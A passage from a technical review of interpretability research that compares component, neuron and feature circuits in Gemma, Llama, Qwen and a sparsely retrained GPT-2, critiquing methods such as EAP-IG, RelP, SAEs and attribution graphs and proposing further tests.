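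The random control for features has a different weakness. Li and Subramani drew it from all features that received a score on at least one training prompt. Many of these will be inactive on a given test prompt, so setting them to zero does nothing. The necessity of the feature circuits, which was between 0.57 and 0.75 on the four tasks where it was clearly positive, may therefore be somewhat too high.

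### Why the feature circuits are ten times smaller

The feature circuits had a tenth as many nodes as the neuron circuits, with about the same necessity and specificity. This seems at first to conflict with Arora and colleagues' finding that neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement can be about as small as feature circuits.

The selection rule explains much of the difference in size. The 10% cut-off keeps about 24,000 neurons per prompt but only 1,100 to 3,100 features, so the neuron circuits start out roughly 8 to 22 times larger. The consensus step then reduces both by similar proportions. A tenfold difference in the final circuits is within that range, so it doesn't show that the task needs ten times as many neurons as features.

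A fairer test would compare circuits of similar size. At K = 1%, the neuron circuits contain about 300 neurons on average, which is close to the 226 features at K = 10%. Comparing the accuracy lost by removing each set would show which explains more with a similar number of nodes.

Even this test would favour features in one way, because the SAEs decompose the residual stream after each layer. Removing one SAE feature can remove the combined contribution of many earlier heads and MLP blocks, whereas removing a neuron removes only that neuron's own contribution.

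### The shared features in IOI

For IOI, the consensus circuit at P = 50% has 256 features. Setting them all to zero left Gemma's accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani removed each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats (natural-log units). A fall of 12 nats divides the probability by about 160,000.

They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features selecting the right name differ between prompts. This is plausible. If Gemma uses a separate feature for each name, a "Mary" feature can matter only in prompts that mention Mary, so it will never appear in as many as half of the circuits.

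The consensus could also be missing features that depend on the order of the names. In GPT-2 small, some features matter only when the correct name comes first, and others only when it comes second. If the prompts are split evenly between the two orders, such a feature can appear in at most half of the circuits, so it would usually miss a 50% threshold even if it is a general part of the mechanism. Building a separate consensus circuit for each order would test whether these features are being left out.

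"Template" is probably too simple a label for the shared features, though. The corrupted prompt swaps the names but keeps the template, so a feature that responded only to the template would have the same activation on both prompts and score zero. The shared features must respond to the names in some way, even if the model can answer correctly without these features.

The two removal tests are also hard to compare because one measures accuracy and the other log-probability. Accuracy can stay at 100% while the correct name becomes much less likely. The second test also removes more than four times as many features as the first. Removing 256 features from each prompt's own circuit and measuring the same quantity in both tests would isolate the effect of choosing features separately for each prompt.

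The SAE errors also complicate the result, because Li and Subramani calculated each error term on the original prompt and kept it fixed when they removed features. On the task prompts, the errors contained from 6% of the residual stream's variance at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. The model therefore still had access to any information about the correct name that the SAEs missed. The large fall in log-probability shows that the features matter a great deal, but the 100% accuracy doesn't prove that the 256 shared features are irrelevant.

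### Changing the method changes the circuit more than changing the task

In Li and Subramani's results, EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, as mentioned earlier. Across the same five models, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks, such as addition and science questions, averaged 0.56. Switching methods therefore changed the list of components more, on average, than switching tasks.

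Part of the 0.56 comes from MLP blocks, since circuits that contain most of a model's blocks overlap heavily by chance. The contents of the two IOI circuits in Gemma-2-2B show how different the methods' results can be:

| Method | Attention heads | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1 | 21 |
| RelP | 17 | 4 |

The smaller numbers in each column add up to five, so the two circuits share at most five components, and their Jaccard index is at most 5/38, or about 0.13. RelP's result is what one would expect from GPT-2 small, where the hand-found IOI circuit consists entirely of attention heads. This doesn't prove that RelP is right, because Gemma is a different model, but a component-level IOI circuit with a single head would be a strange reference for judging a feature circuit.

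The conclusion about specificity also depends on the method. Gemma's component circuits had an average specificity gap of 13.1 percentage points of accuracy with RelP, compared with 0.4 with EAP-IG. In the Llama and Qwen models, the RelP gap was close to zero. Component circuits in Gemma can therefore be specific, but the RelP circuits had an average necessity of only 0.11, so removing them did little more damage than removing a random set.

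Several differences between the methods could contribute to this, including RelP's frozen attention patterns. EAP-IG's averaging of gradients seems to matter least, because EAP-IG and ordinary attribution patching ranked the components almost identically (average rank correlation 0.977).

The methods' results were more consistent for the broader pattern in Gemma. Component circuits had the highest reuse and the smallest specificity gap under both methods, while neuron and feature circuits were similar to each other. The contrast between coarse and fine nodes is therefore more reliable than any one list of components.

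The contrast between components and neurons also doesn't depend much on setting activations to zero. Li and Subramani repeated those tests by replacing activations with their averages over corrupted prompts. For both methods, the resulting accuracy drops correlated with the drops from zeroing at 0.97 for components and at 0.80 or above for neurons. They did not report the same check for features.

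### How both levels can be right

A component can appear in every task's circuit and still do something different in each one. In Llama-3.2-3B, three heads appear in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. One of them, head 4.10, puts 76% of its attention from the last token on the start-of-text marker. Researchers call such a head an attention sink because most of its attention goes to a token that carries little information about the prompt.

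Head 15.18, by contrast, puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, and which tokens it attends to there depends on the task. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the "true" and "false" values in Boolean logic, and 47% on the names in IOI. This head therefore doesn't fit Li and Subramani's summary of the shared heads as generic attention sinks.

A component-level circuit shows only that head 15.18 matters in all three tasks. A feature circuit could show that the head moves numbers in one task and names in another, in which case the features would be specific to each task even though the tasks share the head.

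The same can happen in MLP blocks. Suppose two tasks each use ten features in every MLP block and share none of them. Their feature circuits would have a Jaccard index of 0, but replacing each feature with the block that contains it would raise the index to 1. It would be correct to call the circuits task-specific at the feature level and shared at the block level.

So the results for Gemma don't show whether the component and feature circuits describe the same computation or different ones, because circuits can cause similar accuracy drops without following the same path through the model. Cross-ablation could distinguish these possibilities.

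### Matching the features to components

Li and Subramani took their SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection for the Gemma 2 models. They could have matched features to components more directly with other dictionaries from that collection. For every layer of Gemma-2-2B, it includes separate SAEs for the attention heads' concatenated outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream. It also includes transcoders for the MLP blocks.

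Features from the attention and MLP SAEs are much easier to assign to components than residual-stream features are. Running the same procedure on those SAEs would allow a real test of whether the two levels overlap.

This might also reduce the problem of the error terms. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions, the model's text predictions worsened more with residual-stream SAEs than with those for MLP or attention outputs. They suspect this is because all communication between earlier and later layers passes through the residual stream, while a single block adds only a small part of it.

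Li and Subramani did not test transcoders, which would be the best choice for a comparison with attribution graphs. Evidence from other models suggests that in late layers, transcoder circuits would behave even more like neuron circuits than the SAE circuits did. When Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from transcoder features and from neurons in the same model, the graphs often contained nodes with similar connections and effects on the output.

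They also trained transcoders of increasing width on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The share of neurons with at least one closely matching feature rose from 78% with 32,000 features to 93% with 256,000, then levelled off. In the matched pairs, the neuron's activation predicted very well whether the feature was active. If transcoders for Gemma-2-2B are similar, many late-layer features in its circuits could be matched to particular neurons, and would be roughly as specific as those neurons.

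Early layers are harder to predict because far fewer transcoder features match neurons there. Neuron and residual-stream feature circuits agree in Gemma, but both sets of results are averages over the whole model, so this agreement doesn't make early layers easier to predict.

### Both methods on reasoning models

In September 2025, another group of researchers used EAP-IG and sparse feature circuits to study how further training turns a language model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. They ran EAP-IG on attention heads, mostly in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and versions of it that had been further trained in different ways. The prompts were competition maths problems with sampled solutions. They found that the circuits included new heads after further training.

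For the feature analysis, they compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used SAE features for the residual stream but kept each attention and MLP block whole, because training SAEs for those would have been too expensive. The two models also had different dictionaries, which ruled out matching one feature to another. Instead, the researchers added up the absolute scores within each layer, separately for attention, MLP and residual-stream nodes. If $I$ is the resulting share of importance, the change is

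$$\frac{I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}}{I_{\text{after}} + I_{\text{before}}}$$

An increase from 2% to 6% of the total importance would give 0.5.

Attention in layer 0 became much more important after training, and residual-stream features gained importance in the middle and late layers. MLP blocks also gained importance in the later layers, but less. The researchers consider this consistent with the head circuits, in which early heads also emerged.

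The evidence for agreement on layers is weak. The main head circuits came from Qwen models and the feature analysis from Llama, so their layer numbers correspond only roughly, as early or late. The closest parallel is a Qwen model that also learned from DeepSeek-R1. The five new heads given as examples for that model are in layers 5 to 7. Head 0.8 is given as an example only for models with other kinds of training.

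The attention blocks had no SAE dictionary, so the increase in layer 0 shows agreement between two component-level measurements of early attention. Only the residual-stream result depends on SAE features.

The analyses do not compare roles. Summing the scores by layer removed the information about which features they came from, and treating each attention block as a single unit made it impossible to tell which heads had become more important.

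## GPT-2 retrained to use sparse attention

Most of the comparisons so far left the model unchanged. Draye and colleagues, who devised the method of stopping one head at a time, instead retrained GPT-2 small so that its heads attend to very few tokens. They then looked for head circuits and built attribution graphs in both the original and the retrained model. If the two kinds of circuit are hard to match because each task is spread across too many heads, they should be easier to match in the retrained model.

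### Gates on attention

Softmax gives every earlier token some attention, however little, so an ordinary head never ignores a token completely. Penalising those shares would make them small without making them zero. Draye and colleagues therefore put a gate on every query–key pair, meaning every pair of tokens that a head could connect. The gate $G_{ij}$ is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and training draws it at random:

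$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\right)$$

$q_i$ is the query at the current token, $k_j$ is the key at an earlier one, and $\sigma$ turns their score into the probability that the gate opens. This probability is 88% for a score of 2 and about 2% for a score of −4. The head multiplies its usual attention share by the gate, so a closed gate blocks all information from that token. The gates reuse the existing queries and keys, so training can start from GPT-2's weights.

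The penalty is the expected number of open gates. Without a counterweight, training would close them all, so the method also sets a limit $\tau$ on the model's prediction loss:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\theta} \left[\sum \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) + \lambda\,(\text{loss} - \tau)\right]$$

The sum runs over all pairs, heads and layers, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. While the loss is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the pressure to close gates grows. When the loss goes over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and accuracy takes priority. Draye and colleagues also found that adding a term to keep the new model's predictions close to the original's helped.

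Retraining raised GPT-2's loss from 3.48 to 3.501, just above the limit of 3.50, so the model gives the correct next token about 2% less probability on average. Only 0.22% of the query–key pairs stayed open. A head has 2,080 possible pairs on a 64-token text, the length used in training, so an average head uses about five if the percentage is a share of those pairs. The same method left 0.44% open in the much larger OLMo-7B, whose benchmark scores stayed close to the original model's.

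The gates also make attention easier to explain. Each gate depends only on the score for one pair of tokens, so QK attribution can explain whether the two tokens are connected by splitting that score into pairs of features. It doesn't fully explain how much attention one token gives the other, because that also depends on other tokens' scores, which QK attribution leaves out.

A head in the retrained model can also do nothing, by closing all its gates. In the original GPT-2, heads in later layers put much of their attention on the start of the text, probably because each head's attention weights must add up to 1. In the retrained model, this pattern almost disappears from layer 5 onwards.

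### Fewer heads at both levels

To find the component-level circuits, Draye and colleagues patched each attention head separately and ranked the heads by importance. They then kept the top-ranked heads running, froze the rest, and counted how many heads they needed for 90% of the logit difference. In one test, GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters. The original model needed 61 of its 144 heads, and the retrained one needed nine, most of which looked like clean induction heads.

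They did the same for IOI and greater-than, using prompts much like those used to find the original circuits by hand. For OLMo, they used a longer version of IOI and a task about documenting Python functions. To study features, they trained one cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the original GPT-2 and another on the retrained one. They then built attribution graphs and divided each edge among heads by stopping the heads one at a time.

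| | Component-level circuits | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Original and retrained GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B | Original and retrained GPT-2 small |
| Prompts | 20 per task | Ten graphs, from IOI, greater-than and two other kinds of prompt |
| What the 90% refers to | The logit difference, with the other heads frozen | The attribution of an edge, with attention patterns frozen |
| Reduction in heads | 1.4 to 4.5 times | 3.4 times |
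| Reduction in query–key pairs | 5.4 to 97 times | 16.1 times |

Sparse attention accounts for part of the drop in query–key pairs automatically, since a pair with a closed gate can't belong to any circuit. The drop in heads is more informative, but the original model's head counts may be higher than the number of heads it needs. When several heads can do the same job, patching any one of them changes little, so a ranking based on patching single heads can place all of them too low.

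Another reason for caution is that Draye and colleagues froze heads at either zero or their average, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. The LessWrong post *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* examined a related kind of model, in which most of the weights are zero. Setting nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, but small circuits could be misleading. In one test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the search for circuits used only prompts in which the names had different genders. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits failed almost completely. They had probably picked the opposite of the second name's gender, which is a different algorithm.

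That search trained its circuits to do well on the task, whereas Draye and colleagues only ranked heads, so their method is less likely to produce a mechanism the model doesn't use. But a circuit's smaller size is weak evidence that it is more faithful.

The table also doesn't show how many of the heads that patching ranks highest for IOI carry the important edges in the IOI graphs, and Draye and colleagues don't report it. This overlap is the result that matters most for comparing the two levels. Retraining shortens both lists of heads, which makes them easier to compare, but they could still contain different heads. The published measurements would be almost enough to check this, at least for IOI and greater-than.

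### From "large" to "small"

One prompt shows how the two levels can fit together. Given *The opposite of "large" is "*, the retrained GPT-2 predicts "small". After pruning, the attribution graph for this prompt has 82 features, most of them in four groups: opposition features, size features, features for text inside quotation marks (which Draye and colleagues call bracket features), and a few nodes at or near the output "small".

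The size features at the word "large" connect directly to the output "small". Five heads, each with a single query–key pair, carry 80% of the attribution along these edges. In the original GPT-2, the same share takes more than forty heads. All five heads sit in late layers, read from "large" and write to the last token. They work in parallel, so stopping them one at a time doesn't count any path twice.

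To explain why these heads attend to "large", Draye and colleagues traced which features feed their queries and keys. Quotation-mark features at the last token drive the query, and features for size and opposition at "large" drive the key. (One of the paper's tables swaps the query and key labels, but the text must be right because a key at "large" can't depend on a later token.) The heads' OV circuits then turn "large" into "small".

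This gives a complete path from a feature edge to a few heads, and from those heads to the features behind their attention. The only evidence for this path is attribution within the graph.

Kamath and colleagues had gone further with the French version of this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku by suppressing features for "opposite", which changed the answer. Draye and colleagues consider the two results consistent. In both models, a small group of heads carries the reversal, but the "opposite" features act on the query in Haiku and on the key in the retrained GPT-2. The arrangement in GPT-2 suggests that earlier attention has already marked "large" as the word to reverse.

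The group labels are also rather loose. One feature in the "opposite" group is most active on the word "wider", in phrases such as "a slightly wider range".

### How much of the original circuit remains

Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two models on the IOI and greater-than tasks. About 40–50% were the same, which is a Jaccard index of roughly 0.25 to 0.33.

How impressive this overlap is depends on the length of the lists, which the paper doesn't report. Two random lists of 20 heads out of 144 would share 14% on average, while lists of 61 would share 42%. Some of the missing overlap could also be noise in the ranking. Measuring how much the original model's list changes between two sets of prompts would help estimate that noise.

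The overlap between individual query–key pairs was much lower. For each head, the pairs still open in the retrained model were compared with an equal number of the strongest pairs in the original. Over 300 pieces of web text, 5–10% matched, against 2–5% when heads were paired at random. The retrained heads therefore keep some of their original attention pattern, but mostly attend to different places.

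Retraining doesn't always change a circuit this much. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found 72 heads that Llama-7B uses to keep track of which object is in which box. In three versions of Llama-7B trained further on conversations or arithmetic, the same heads alone recovered 88–97% of the full model's accuracy on this task.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2 small trained on IOI itself. After three passes through the data, the model's logit difference had grown much larger, and the old circuit still produced about 80% of it. But some heads had changed roles. Head 10.10, a Backup Name Mover in the original model, had become a regular Name Mover.

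These figures measure how well an old circuit works in a new model, so they aren't directly comparable with an overlap of 40–50%. The training goals also differed. Neither kind of training penalised attention, whereas sparse retraining rewards the model for dropping connections it doesn't need. Draye and colleagues accept this and say they aimed to reorganise the computation, not to preserve the original circuit.

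This limits what the "large" example can tell us about GPT-2. The five heads are good evidence about the retrained model, and they show that a network of this size can reverse the word with only five, but they don't show that the rest of the original's forty-odd heads are unnecessary. The original heads might be redundant copies of one operation, in which case the retrained model is a fair summary, or they might each contribute something different that retraining moved elsewhere.

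Similar predictions on ordinary text don't show that the retrained model computes them the same way as the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found that simplified versions of a transformer could closely match it on familiar kinds of input but differ from it on new ones. They used a different kind of simplification, but a retrained copy could also differ from the original on new kinds of input.

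### Testing the original model

The most direct test would examine the same five heads in the original GPT-2. If they play the same role there, keeping only their attention from the last token to "large" should preserve most of the preference for "small", and blocking that attention should remove much of the preference. Blocking five other late heads with similar attention to "large" would be a control. The original model may also have backup heads that take over, as it does for IOI, so the test should measure the effect both with the other heads free to change and with them frozen.

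A second test would insert each head's attention pattern from the sparse model into the original GPT-2, which is possible because both models have the same 144 heads. Chhabra and colleagues did this with their own retrained GPT-2 and measured the change in logit difference, which showed that the circuit's heads had become better at IOI. But in the sparse model, closed gates leave a head's attention shares adding up to less than one, so a weaker result could just mean that less information got through. Rescaling the shares to add up to one would test this.

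Features are harder to transfer because the two CLTs learned separate dictionaries, so a "large" feature in one may have no counterpart in the other. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), the study of reasoning models described earlier, had the same problem.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) offer a possible solution in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained a model whose weights are mostly zero alongside an ordinary one. They also trained "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP block. To test the translation, they ran hybrids that do part of the computation in each model, and trained these hybrids to match the ordinary model's predictions.

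The bridges translate a change to one readable unit in the sparse model into a change in the ordinary model. Gao and colleagues took a unit that records whether quoted text in Python code began with a single or a double quotation mark, and set it to the wrong value. The translated change made the ordinary model much more likely to close the text with the wrong mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

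A bridge could carry a feature change over to the original GPT-2. If replacing "large" with "small" in the size features that the five heads read at "large" made the original model answer "large", the feature side of the explanation would hold in both models. To test the attention side, one could remove the "opposite" features from only those heads' keys and check whether the original heads stop attending to the word. Both tests should include prompts unlike the one that produced the graph, such as prompts with other antonyms or without quotation marks, because the quotation-mark features may matter only for this phrasing.
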